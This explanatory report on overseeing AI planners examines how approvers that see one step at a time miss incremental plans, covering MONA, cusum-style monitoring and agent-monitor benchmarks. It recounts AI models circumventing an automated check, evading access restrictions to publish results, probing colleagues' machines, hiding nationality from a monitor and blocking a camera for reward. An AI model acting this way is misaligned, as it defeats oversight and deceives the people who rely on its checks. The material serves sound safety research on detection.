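### Old work still steers new models

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested more recent models, but on searching rather than approving. Their agents had to answer questions about fictional events by searching a small collection of documents. Before an agent started, the researchers filled its history with ten searches along a route that could never reach the answer. A comparison history had the same layout and nearly the same length, but its searches followed no particular route. The researchers then checked whether the agent's next searches returned mostly documents from the right route.

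With the neutral history, eight of the nine models always found the right route. With the dead-end history, the success rate fell by 15 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next fell from 87% to 23.5%, and only MiniMax M2.5 showed no change. In a separate comparison, the researchers described the same notes as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's and detected no difference.

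This looks like a sunk-cost effect, but the agent may partly have been following instructions. The researchers prompted it to continue from where it had left off, with no indication that the route had failed. When they instead steered agents into doing the fruitless work themselves, many runs ended too early to be informative, but the agents that got far enough usually changed course. The clearest conclusion is that a history full of one approach makes a model somewhat more likely to continue with it, whoever supposedly did the work.

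### Recorded verdicts in a file

Khullar and colleagues found that models judged work best when the user presented it in a new conversation. If the work's stated author hardly affects a model's judgment but its position in the conversation affects it a good deal, it is reasonable to infer that giving an evaluator its old verdicts in a file should do less harm than leaving them in a continuing conversation. But a verdict in a file can still influence the model in other ways.

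In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) to approve or deny refunds and insurance claims under written rules. They chose close calls and showed the model three similar past cases with each. Changing only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of rules.

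The placement of the past cases did not matter. For DeepSeek, the effect was 41 to 46 points whether they appeared in the user's message, in the model's own turn or as the result of a database search. This is evidence against a simple rule that files are safe and conversations are not. It does not contradict Khullar and colleagues, who found the strongest leniency when the work was the model's own, because the past cases in this experiment were not the model's work.

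The effect also depended on how closely the past cases matched the request being judged. When they resembled a different request under the same rules, changing their verdicts moved DeepSeek's approvals by only 9 points. The purchasing planner's proposals are nearly identical, so an evaluator that sees five of them marked "approved" is working under the conditions where past verdicts had the most influence.

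The facts of past cases had the opposite effect. DeepSeek approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval, possibly because a borderline request looks weak beside clearly good ones. When these cases came without verdicts, its approval rate was 22 points lower than when a search returned nothing. Even when they included the correct "approve" verdicts, it approved 44% of requests, compared with 55% when it saw no past cases. Seeing sound approvals therefore need not make an evaluator approve too readily.

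This strictness was about as strong for requests that human reviewers would have approved as for those they would have denied, so it did not reflect better judgement. It might still help with Northfield, because an evaluator that sees the move from 20% to 30% beside the one from 70% to 80% might examine the later move more closely. But this is a guess, since the experiment used separate customers' requests, not successive steps of one plan.

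An earlier score can influence an AI judge much as an earlier verdict can. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that the judge may see an old score as a tag on revised work, a label from an earlier stage or the result of its own previous round. Yao and colleagues cite the paper as showing that a prior score for the same item pulls the new score towards the old one. A planner that revises a rejected proposal and resubmits it with its old score attached would create this problem even in a new conversation.

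There is less evidence on the effect of a model's own earlier verdicts. Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek decide three easy cases and then a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9 points less often after three approvals than after three denials, a difference that could easily be chance. Its own approvals therefore did not seem to make it more generous, but they were correct and concerned other customers' requests, so the model had no mistake to defend. Yao and colleagues also cite Temkit (2026), who tested 12 models and found that the positive or negative tone of earlier turns shifted later judgements, mostly when the model was uncertain.

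Starting a new conversation should therefore remove much of a model's leniency towards its own work, but old verdicts and scores will still influence it if they remain in the file. This is a stronger reason for caution about past verdicts than the experiments on people provided, at least when the approver is an AI and the proposals are nearly identical.

### Approval over many cycles

None of these experiments followed an evaluator through repeated approvals of one failing project. Barkett and colleagues stopped after a second investment, and Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study realistic tasks with many turns. They also did not study what happens when a long conversation outgrows the context window and the system replaces its early turns with a summary. Nobody knows whether a summary that a model writes of its own past verdicts would affect it more like a file or more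 like a continuing conversation, since it is partly both.

Small differences in a single round could matter a great deal over several rounds. Suppose an evaluator in a new conversation would wrongly approve another payment for the link 10% of the time, and an evaluator looking at its own earlier approvals would do so 50% of the time. These rates are invented, but Khullar and colleagues found the same ratio for insecure patches in one setting. The chance of three wrong approvals in a row would be 0.1³, or one in 1,000, for the first evaluator and 0.5³, or one in eight, for the second.

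That calculation assumes that each approval has no effect on the next, which nobody has tested. Each approval might make another more likely, or the growing list of failed forecasts might eventually outweigh the approvals, as sometimes happens in experiments where people face several rounds of bad news.

Testing this would not be expensive. Malberg and colleagues spent less than $800 on model access for their entire project. Researchers could run the purchasing example for eight quarters with the same proposals each time. Some evaluators would work in one continuing conversation, some would get a file with past verdicts, some would get the same file without the verdicts, and others would see no history. The researchers would record the quarter in which each evaluator first refused to pay for the link. They would also need a second project that deserved to continue, because otherwise an evaluator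 that rejected everything would get the best score.

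## What does an approver miss by seeing one cycle at a time?

An approver who sees only the present proposal cannot tell a harmless request from the last step of an incremental plan if both use the same words. Removing the record keeps an approver's old verdicts from influencing it, but also removes information that the approver cannot recover by reading the proposal more carefully. How much harm this does depends on what else the approver can see, how easily the company can reverse a mistake, and what the planner's developers rewarded it for.

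### Two histories, one proposal

Suppose the head of purchasing reads a one-line proposal to move 10% of orders to Northfield at a lower price. Northfield might have 20% of the orders now, and this could be the first such proposal. Or it might already have 90%, after seven approved moves. The head of purchasing should approve the move in the first case and send it to the board in the second, but the proposal is the same in both.

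To put this generally, let *h* be the full history of a project up to and including the current proposal, and let *v*(*h*) be the part of it that the approver sees. The approver's decision *D* can depend only on what they see, so it is *D*(*v*(*h*)). If two histories look the same to the approver, then:

*v*(*h*₁) = *v*(*h*₂), and therefore *D*(*v*(*h*₁)) = *D*(*v*(*h*₂))

The approver has to give both the same answer. If only one deserves approval, that answer is wrong for one of them.

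Deciding at random doesn't help. An approver who accepts this wording with probability *q* lets the harmful move through with probability *q* and blocks the harmless one with probability 1 − *q*. The two error rates always add up to 1, so the approver does no better than by tossing a coin. An approver can refuse every such request, but then the company never gets the better price.

This argument holds however *D* works, so a wiser manager or a more capable AI model would face the same limit. The only remedy is to change *v* by showing the approver more. The limit also applies to an approver who sees part of the record. For example, an overseer that reads only the last three states cannot distinguish between histories that differ only in earlier states.

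In practice, two proposals rarely match exactly, and a careful reader may find a clue in the wording. But the planner writes the proposals, so it determines which clues appear. It could remove them all without meaning to deceive, by filling in the same short template every quarter.

### What the present state can replace

If the head of purchasing also sees Northfield's current share, she or he can tell the two cases apart. An approver needs no history if the right decision depends only on the proposal and the current state of the world, and the approver sees that state in full. A chess player who takes over someone else's game can usually find a good move from the board alone, although a few rules, such as castling, depend on earlier moves.

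The mandate's ban on sole sourcing depends only on Northfield's current share, so an approver who sees that share can enforce it, but only at the eighth move, which may be too late. A better mandate might require the board's consent for any share above 60%. An approver with no history could then stop the fifth move, which would take Northfield from 60% to 70%. This works only if somebody foresees the danger and chooses a figure at the start, and if the company measures the right thing. Northfield's share is in a sales report, but the other suppliers' willingness to bid again probably isn't in any report.

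An approver who sees only the current cycle can't tell which way things are moving. Suppose Northfield has 60% of the orders and the planner proposes 70%. If Northfield's share has varied seasonally between 50% and 70% for years, the proposal is routine. But if it has risen from 20% to 60% in the past four quarters, the same pace would make Northfield the sole supplier within another year.

A refused proposal may leave no trace in the present state, because nobody carried it out. Suppose the planner proposes a five-year exclusive contract with Northfield, the head of purchasing turns it down, and the planner submits a reworded version each week. If each reading has an independent 10% chance of a mistaken approval, the chance of at least one in seven attempts is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. An approver who knew about the first six refusals could ask what had changed.

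The sequence can also be evidence of the planner's purpose. A planner might justify one move to Northfield by price, the next by delivery times and another by quality. Each reason may be true, but only someone who reads them together will notice that the reasons change while the supplier stays the same. This is weak evidence, because a better supplier might well be better in all three respects, but it would justify a closer look.

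### Four ways that small steps add up

Whether an approver can do without the record depends partly on how the steps build on each other.

**Totals that pass a limit** are the simplest case. Eight moves of 10% exhaust the other suppliers' share, and small payments can together exceed a budget even if each is too small to need a second signature. This is why some laws forbid splitting a project into parts to avoid a review. An approver who sees an up-to-date total usually does not need to see the individual steps, if somebody has set a limit for the total.

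**Parts that combine** can do harm even when no total is large. In one quarter, the company might let Northfield see its sales forecasts to plan production. In another, it might accept a contract that lets Northfield change its prices at short notice. Either arrangement is reasonable alone, but together they let Northfield raise its prices just when the company most needs Northfield's parts. An approver could discover this from a list of every permission and contract now in force, without knowing their history. But 40 items make 780 pairs, and an approver who sees only the newest contract has no reason to check any of them.

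**A baseline that shifts with each approval** weakens a rule each time it is applied. Suppose the mandate lets the component's price rise by at most 5% each quarter. After eight rises of 5%, the price is 48% higher (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48), though no single rise broke the rule. An approver who sees today's price can't detect this without also knowing the original one. Heath (2026) suggests in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an automated computer security system could drift in a similar way if it kept narrowing what counts as an attack to reduce false alarms. Each adjustment would be defensible, but the system would gradually stop detecting real attacks.

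**Alternatives that disappear** may be the hardest to catch, because they can make a bad course look better as it continues. When Northfield had 30% of the orders, the company could easily have moved 10% back to a rival. Once the rivals have closed their production lines, sending the last orders to Northfield may be the cheapest choice. An approver who correctly compares today's options would then approve the eighth move on its merits. The mistake was made in the earlier moves, when nobody considered the loss of other suppliers. Approvers could have considered it without seeing any history if each proposal had stated which options it would close, but a planner that looks only for the best price has no reason to include that.

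An approver with a full view of the present would therefore catch many accumulated effects, though sometimes too late. To detect a shifting baseline, the approver would also need at least one number from the past. Few approvers have a full view of the present.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how a model in limited internal use exposed the weakness of checking one action at a time. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods.

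In one case, a user asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had already submitted successful answers, which were private, and tried to get them. An automated check blocked the attempt. The model then continued in a form the check did not recognise, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so to get around the check.

OpenAI presents this as an example of steps that can each look acceptable while together leading to an outcome nobody would have approved. That fits what an automated check could detect, but the first attempt was clearly unacceptable, and a careful person might have objected to the later steps even without knowing about it. The record of the attempts made the problem much easier to recognise, because an approver who knew about the block would have seen the later steps as a second try at something forbidden,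 without having to work out what they were for.

The model's words provided the clearest evidence of purpose. This complicates the case for hiding an agent's prose from its checker, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. A checker that never reads a planner's reasons cannot be persuaded by them, but it also misses any outright admission they contain. Designers could have one checker read the reasons and another ignore them.

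In another case, the model had conflicting instructions. The person running the test told it to post its results only on an internal chat service, but the public benchmark's instructions said to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour looking for a way past the restrictions on outside access, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up. The model was apparently trying to follow an instruction, so the danger came from its persistence, not a plan to deceive. An approver could have learned about that hour of effort only from the record.

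OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A sequence of steps can therefore depart from its mandate because the planner has lost track of the mandate. An approver who sees only the latest step, without the mandate, could not correct this.

After these incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a trajectory monitor, which checks the whole sequence of the model's actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

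Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the network and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, all without a good reason.

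This result is encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI did not report how many actions the safeguards caught or missed, or how often they interrupted harmless work. It said that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. The replays did not necessarily repeat the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary from run to run and OpenAI could not reconstruct the situations perfectly. OpenAI also did not report a comparison with an otherwise identical monitor that saw one action at a time. The incidents are good evidence that checks on single actions can fail, but the replays do not show how much of the improvement came from seeing the whole sequence.

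### Splitting without scheming

A planner can learn to split its plans into acceptable steps without intending to evade anyone. Suppose Northfield offers a large discount to any customer that buys only from it, and the company tries out two planners. One proposes moving all the remaining orders to Northfield at once, which the approvers accept 10% of the time. The other proposes moving them in eight small steps, and the approvers accept each step 95% of the time, so all eight get through about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). If the company keeps whichever planner saves more money over two years, it will probably keep the one that splits.

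Neither planner needs to want to mislead an approver, or even understand what one is. The company has selected for splitting by rewarding its result. Developers can do the same automatically through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and training makes those that lead to high scores more likely. If the score includes savings from later quarters, the discount in the eighth quarter also makes the small move in the first more likely.

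This selection happens only if approvers are more lenient towards the steps than towards the whole plan, and if the reward reaches across cycles. The first condition seems common and may partly explain why Claude Code's users reject plans more often than single actions. Developers have more control over the second, because they decide which later results count towards the score for an earlier step.

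### Removing the reward for later cycles

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to remove the second condition during training. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by following a strategy that its designers would not want. Under the paper's definition, at least two of the steps must be necessary for the high score but insufficient on their own. The parts of a combined plan fit this description closely.

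Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action so as to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the present step, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are rewards for later steps, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the sum with:

*r*₁ + *A*₁

*A*₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the present step will be in the future. A planner trained this way can still learn to take steps that help later, but only when the overseer expects them to. It would get no credit in the first quarter for the discount that arrives in the eighth unless the overseer had already predicted the discount and liked the steps leading to it.

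Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show what this changes. In their analysis, a system has an incentive to control anything through which its action can affect its reward. Under MONA, later states and rewards no longer affect the reward for the present action, so training gives the system no reason to prepare a trick for a later step. The system still has a reason to make the present step look good to the overseer.

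#### The experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each comparison, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, the measured score was lower, but the programs were better.

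In the second, the same kind of model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way scored far above 70%, even though a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its rewritten applications. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, so it must have been passing the information on in some hidden way. In one example, it described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality made little difference.

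The third setting was a simple game on a grid, where the system had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With a long enough planning horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward, but under MONA it pushed in only one.

These results support the central claim that removing reward across steps can stop a system from learning to combine steps. But the researchers designed all three settings to produce the problem, and two of the settings had only two steps. In a fourth setting, where pairs of models bid in auctions, ordinary training did not produce lasting collusion, so MONA had nothing to prevent. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan (2025) that they had hoped for highly realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them.

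The experiments also leave some doubt about why MONA worked, because the existing tendencies of the model or the scorer may partly explain the results. Lindner told Filan that the AI that scored the programming tests probably favoured thorough ones, although it was instructed to assess only correctness. Without that preference, easy tests might have scored just as well. In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and ordinary training still produced much the same hidden method. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality.

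#### When approval depends on results

The protection can disappear if approval depends on what happens after a step. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task in which a fixed copy of the model completed the job and its decision determined the approval for the first step. Reward from the later step could then reach the model being trained through the approval score, and that model soon learned to word its summaries so that the fixed copy used nationality without any explicit mention of it.

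An approver can still use past results. If the link fails in one quarter, the approver can take that failure into account when judging the next payment without changing the training score for the previous one. In the comments under an online post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, the team replied that overseers "do get to see the history of the trajectory". MONA limits how far ahead an agent is trained to seek rewards, but it does not require hiding the history from the approver.

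Later work has begun to test approval from less reliable judges. Heath, an independent researcher, used data DeepMind had released for the grid game to confirm that ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time. With MONA and an exact approval score, the system never hacked and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the exact score with one from a simple trained model. The best version of this setup also showed no hacking, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

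That low figure is weak evidence because Heath trained these systems for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with around a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Heath also points out that a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have produced a useful system or brought the hacking back.

#### What MONA would not catch

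MONA would remove the incentive to split a plan to get a distant discount. It might not stop the purchasing planner, because the current quarter's lower price is enough reason for each move, and an approver who considered the moves separately might support them all. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that the path to a bad result might be the one that "seems best to humans at each step".

Looking ahead does not always help the approver either. Filan pointed out that an approver is safe if they don't foresee the high reward, or if they foresee it and realise that the route to it is bad. The danger comes when they correctly predict the reward but overlook how the planner will get it. The head of purchasing might score moving orders to Northfield highly because they predict a large discount, without realising that the discount depends on having no other supplier. Lindner thought this combination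 unlikely in most cases but agreed that it could happen, for instance if the approver relied on a prediction market, which would forecast results without explaining them.

A company that buys a finished planner may not know how its developers trained it. The company can also recreate the incentive for splitting by comparing several planners on their total savings over two years and keeping the one that saved the most. This comparison could select for splitting even if the developers used MONA in training.

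### When blindness is cheap and when it is dear

An approver who sees one cycle at a time misses little when the effects of each step soon disappear or remain easy to see and reverse. If an AI planner orders office paper every month, the approver needs to see little more than the current stock and the proposed order. An oversized order fills a cupboard for a few weeks, and the next approver can correct it by reducing the next order. Even a long series of bad orders would show up in the stock figure while the company could still correct the problem.

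Lindner recommends that the step between one judgement and the next be the largest in which an AI can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people can't recover. But a designer needs to apply this test to the whole sequence as well as to each step. The company could reverse any one of the early moves to Northfield within a quarter, but it may be unable to reverse all eight once its other suppliers have gone.

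Seeing only one cycle at a time becomes harmful when effects last, when each step makes them harder to reverse, or when a refused proposal can be resubmitted until somebody accepts it. A planner selected for its results over many cycles makes each of these conditions more likely. Most of them apply to the purchase of components from Northfield.

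## How much does a record of earlier steps improve detection?

A record of earlier steps can make a plan carried out in small steps several times easier to detect, mainly when somebody adds up the steps. In tests on AI agents, checkers that kept a running account of the work usually did much better than checkers that saw only the next action. Showing a checker a few more earlier actions has sometimes helped very little. Hospitals and nuclear inspectors have long used statistics to look for harm that builds up gradually, and their methods show where the gain comes from.

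### Adding up weak suspicions

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives each step of a 20-step project a suspicion score. The scores of harmless steps are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Steps that belong to an incremental plan have a mean score of 0.5. A score of 0.5 is weak evidence of such a plan, because many harmless steps score higher.

An evaluator with no record has to judge each score on its own. Suppose it raises an alarm at any score above 3. A harmless step scores that high with probability 0.00135, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 20-step project is 1 − 0.99865²⁰, or 2.7%. A step in an incremental plan scores above 3 with probability 0.0062, so the evaluator catches 1 − 0.9938²⁰, or 12%, of incremental plans.

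An evaluator that keeps the scores can add them. The total for 20 harmless steps has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √20, or 4.47, because random errors partly cancel. An incremental plan's total averages 20 × 0.5 = 10, which is 2.24 standard deviations higher. To keep false alarms at 2.7%, the evaluator sets the alarm at a total of 8.6. An incremental plan exceeds that total 62% of the time.

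The advantage depends on how the plan affects the scores, as the table shows. Every row has the same 2.7% rate of false alarms.

| Effect of the plan on the scores | Caught by an alarm on single scores | Caught by an alarm on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Raises every score by 0.5 | 12% | 62% |
| Raises every score by 0.2 | 5% | 15% |
| Raises one score by 5 and leaves the rest alone | 98% | 21% |

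In the last row, the plan has one blatant step, and adding 19 ordinary scores to that step's score only hides it. An evaluator should therefore keep both alarms. *DreamGuard* (2026), a checker for AI agents, takes this approach, giving each proposed action one score for immediate danger and another for risk built up over earlier steps.

The gain also grows with the length of the project, because the gap between the two totals, in standard deviations, is the average rise in the score times the square root of the number of steps. The eight moves to Northfield would give the evaluator much less evidence. With an average rise of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, the total would catch 19% of such plans, compared with 5% if the evaluator checked each score separately.

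Two of the assumptions are generous. The calculation treats the scores as independent, but an evaluator that scores Northfield's steps slightly too high in one quarter will probably do so every quarter. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, the total catches about 27% of plans instead of 62%. The calculation also assumes that each step looks slightly suspicious. "Move 10% of orders to a cheaper supplier" may not look suspicious at all, and if all twenty steps score zero, the total is also zero. The evaluator would then have to add up something else, such as Northfield's share of the orders.

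The record could also make the evaluator more lenient, which in this example means a higher alarm threshold. The threshold would have to rise by about 1.5 standard deviations, from 8.6 to 15.3, before the total caught as few plans as the single scores do. With a mean of 0.2, a rise of 0.6 standard deviations would be enough.

Leniency of that size is possible. Yao and colleagues produced shifts of 30 to 55 percentage points by changing past verdicts. If those shifts were centred on 50%, they would equal moving a threshold by roughly 0.8 to 1.5 standard deviations. The experiment used close calls and compared files full of approvals with files full of denials, so an ordinary file should have a smaller effect. But old verdicts could plausibly cancel a good part of the improvement in detection that the record provides.

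### Running totals

A simple total works badly if nobody knows when the trouble began. If the planner behaves well for two years and then starts on an incremental plan, the good scores already in the total will offset the bad ones for some time.

The cumulative sum chart, or cusum, deals with this by never letting the total fall below zero. *Debate*, an article comparing ways to monitor surgeons' results, gives the rule as:

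*X*ₜ = max(0, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *m*ₜ)

*X*ₜ is the total after step *t*, starting from zero, and *m*ₜ is the evidence from that step. The user raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen threshold. To calculate the evidence, the probability of the new observation if something is wrong is divided by its probability if all is well, and the logarithm is taken of the result. In the first example, a suspicion score *x* gives evidence of 0.5*x* − 0.125. Harmless steps therefore lower the total by 0.125 on average, and steps in an incremental plan raise it by the same amount. Without the floor at zero, 40 harmless steps would leave the total at about −5, and an incremental plan would take about 40 steps to bring it back to zero.

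In surgery, the weight of a death as evidence also depends on how ill the patient was. If a hospital wants to detect a doubling in the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 10% risk adds 0.60 to the total, while the death of a patient with a 50% risk adds 0.29. A company could weight planning steps in the same way, so that an unusual contract counts for more in a routine purchase than in a reorganisation. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* attributes the popularity of cusum charts to their simplicity and ability to detect small, persistent changes.

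The sequential probability ratio test adds up the same evidence but has two boundaries. If the total rises above the upper one, the user concludes that something is wrong. If it falls below the lower one, the user concludes that all is well and stops. The user keeps watching while the total is between them. The acceptable error rates determine the boundaries. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, they are approximately log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and log(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

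With the suspicion scores from the first example, this test would need about 19 steps on average to identify an incremental plan, but Northfield becomes the sole supplier after eight. The lower boundary is also risky if the planner could change course later, because the user stops watching once the test reaches it.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the test, with those error rates, to past records of 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts to find hospitals where the odds of dying within 30 days were at least twice the expected level. In 83 yearly hospital results, the test raised six alerts at three hospitals, compared with five at two hospitals in the state's public reports. At least one alert concerned a hospital that the state had never flagged. That may have been a false alarm, or the state's method may have missed a problem.

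### Harold Shipman's patients

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered about 236 of his patients over many years. Many were elderly, and a single death in an elderly patient is rarely surprising. Hardly anybody was counting deaths by doctor, so few people noticed the surprising number among his patients.

*Following Shipman* (2003) tested whether cusum charts could have detected Shipman, using annual deaths from 1993 to 1999 for 1,009 doctors in five English health authorities. The researchers chose their thresholds by calculating how often the charts would raise true and false alarms. With a threshold set to detect a rise of four standard deviations in the death rate, the charts flagged Shipman and 11 other doctors.

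Eleven of the other 1,008 doctors also triggered alerts. That is a small share, about 1.1%, but it means only one alert in twelve was for Shipman. Somebody would have had to investigate all twelve doctors with an open mind, because a high death rate can have an innocent cause, such as having many patients in nursing homes.

The test also benefited from hindsight, because its designers knew what kind of killer they were looking for. Researchers who later studied the monitoring of whole medical practices were less hopeful. They concluded that, over three years, no chart they examined would reliably detect a murderer unless he killed patients at home, as Shipman had, and at Shipman's mid-career rate of ten a year.

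One of their reasons applies directly to AI planners. In one pilot, 22.5% of practices merged or split within five years, which interrupted the series of figures. A murderer could also move to another practice. A company would likewise lose its running total if it started a new record whenever it updated its planner or renamed a project.

### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear plants face a similar problem with theft. For each accounting period, the operator calculates the "material unaccounted for":

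opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer should be zero, but it rarely is, because every measurement has some error. A thief who takes less than the usual error each month will not stand out in any one month's figures. Specialists call this kind of gradual theft protracted diversion.

Suppose each stocktake has an error with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and measuring a month's receipts and shipments adds an error of 0.5 kg. The monthly balance has an error of √(1² + 1² + 0.5²) = 1.5 kg. A thief who takes 0.5 kg a month changes that balance by a third of a standard deviation. A monthly alarm set at three standard deviations would have less than a 5% chance of catching the thief in a year.

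When the operator adds up the year's balances, each month's closing stock cancels the next month's opening stock. Only the errors in the first and last stocktakes and the twelve transfers remain, so the error in the total is √(1² + 1² + 12 × 0.5²) = 2.24 kg. The missing 6 kg is 2.7 times that error. An alarm on the total with the same yearly false alarm rate, 1.6%, would catch the thief about 70% of the time.

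The total also depends only on how much has been taken, so a thief can't defeat it by taking more in one month and less in the next. For any particular pattern of theft, another test usually works better, but inspectors want one that works reasonably well against all patterns. A designer who can't predict how a planner will split a plan has a similar need.

A yearly total comes too late to stop most of the theft. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* compared a yearly test of the total with more frequent tests, including cusum tests, and supported making alarm decisions as the data arrive. Successive balances are not independent, because they share a stocktake. Burr and Hamada (2014), in *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data*, described a method that converts the balances into independent figures and then applies a joint cusum test.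 Evaluators whose scores share errors would need a similar correction.

Nuclear material accounting works only for material that someone has recorded. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, defended the importance of this accounting when events in Iraq, North Korea and Iran had drawn attention to undeclared sites. A running total of Northfield's orders would likewise omit its rivals' willingness to bid.

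### Checkers that read an AI agent's earlier actions

Most AI checkers are language models that read some of an agent's earlier actions and judge its next one. Few use a formal cusum. Researchers have begun to measure how much seeing the earlier actions helps.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests checkers on pairs of office workflows that end in the same action. The action is harmless in one workflow, but earlier steps in the other have made it a violation, for instance by putting restricted information into a marketing draft. A checker given only the final action caught 9% of the 100 violations. One that first worked out the state of the workflow caught 96% and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless workflows.

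That gain of 87 points is probably much larger than most companies would see. The researchers deliberately kept only violations that no single action revealed, so an action-only checker was bound to do badly. The better checker also received current facts, such as approval records and labels for sensitive data, which an approver could have without seeing any history.

Having the earlier steps was not enough. A rule-based checker that read them without working out the state left 92% of these violations in place. GuardAgent, which reasons more about the whole sequence, still left 39% in place.

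#### The effect of a longer memory

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained a small model to approve or block the actions of an AI agent that operates a phone. Every version received up to three previous steps. The full version also carried forward a short structured note of what the user had authorised, which instructions came from elsewhere and what the agent had finished.

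With the note, the checker stopped 82.8% of violations, up from 72.8% without it, and interrupted 20.5% of harmless tasks, down from 35.7%. The note reduced both kinds of error, whereas merely making the checker stricter or more lenient would have reduced one and increased the other.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, found almost no benefit from showing an AI judge the agent's last three actions. The judge caught 22 of 38 runs with a violation, up from 20, but raised false alarms on 16 of 34 safe runs, up from 13. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

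The study's own monitor seemed to do far better, catching 94.7% of violations with false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. But it also has access to the type of task, and the violations were concentrated in certain types. Across all 357 runs in the study, a rule that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every communication and data-handling task would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%), with false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor's results are therefore weak evidence that a record of earlier steps improves detection.

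#### Learning to use the history

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a checker to decide when an agent's earlier actions justify stepping in. Before each new action, the checker reads the task, the rules and the history so far, then lets the agent continue, asks a question or stops the agent. In the training data, the researchers marked the first sign of risk, the step that broke a rule and the last point at which stopping would prevent the harm. The reward for each decision depended on its timing relative to these points, so an alarm before the first sign of risk counted as a mistake.

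The tests of StepSafe covered five benchmarks and 4,033 runs. Its smaller version failed to step in before the harm in 27.6% of unsafe runs and flagged 20.0% of safe runs. StepGuard, the best earlier open-source monitor in the comparison, missed 32.7% of unsafe runs and flagged 21.5% of safe ones. Two monitors built to judge whole runs missed only 8.2% and 4.7% of violations, but flagged 58.7% and 65.3% of safe runs. A company would probably switch off a monitor that interrupted most of its sound projects.

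These comparisons use different monitors, so they don't isolate the value of the history, but they show that a checker has to learn how to use it. StepSafe's underlying model, given the same kind of prompt but without the special training, missed 33.3% of unsafe runs and flagged 35.9% of safe ones. When the researchers paired safe and unsafe runs of the same task, it judged both correctly in 36.4% of pairs, compared with 75.5% for StepSafe.

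#### Human approvers

People also seem to benefit from a record. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an AI agent's requests. Those who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% with the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well. Approval of harmless requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 87.5%.

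Participants received the instructions and the log together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the last improvement came from the history. A fourth group saw the same facts with the relevant steps linked together, and approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. After adjustment, its approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower than that of the group given the log, but the uncertainty ranged from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

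Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe. People who see one unsafe request in a thousand might read a log less carefully.

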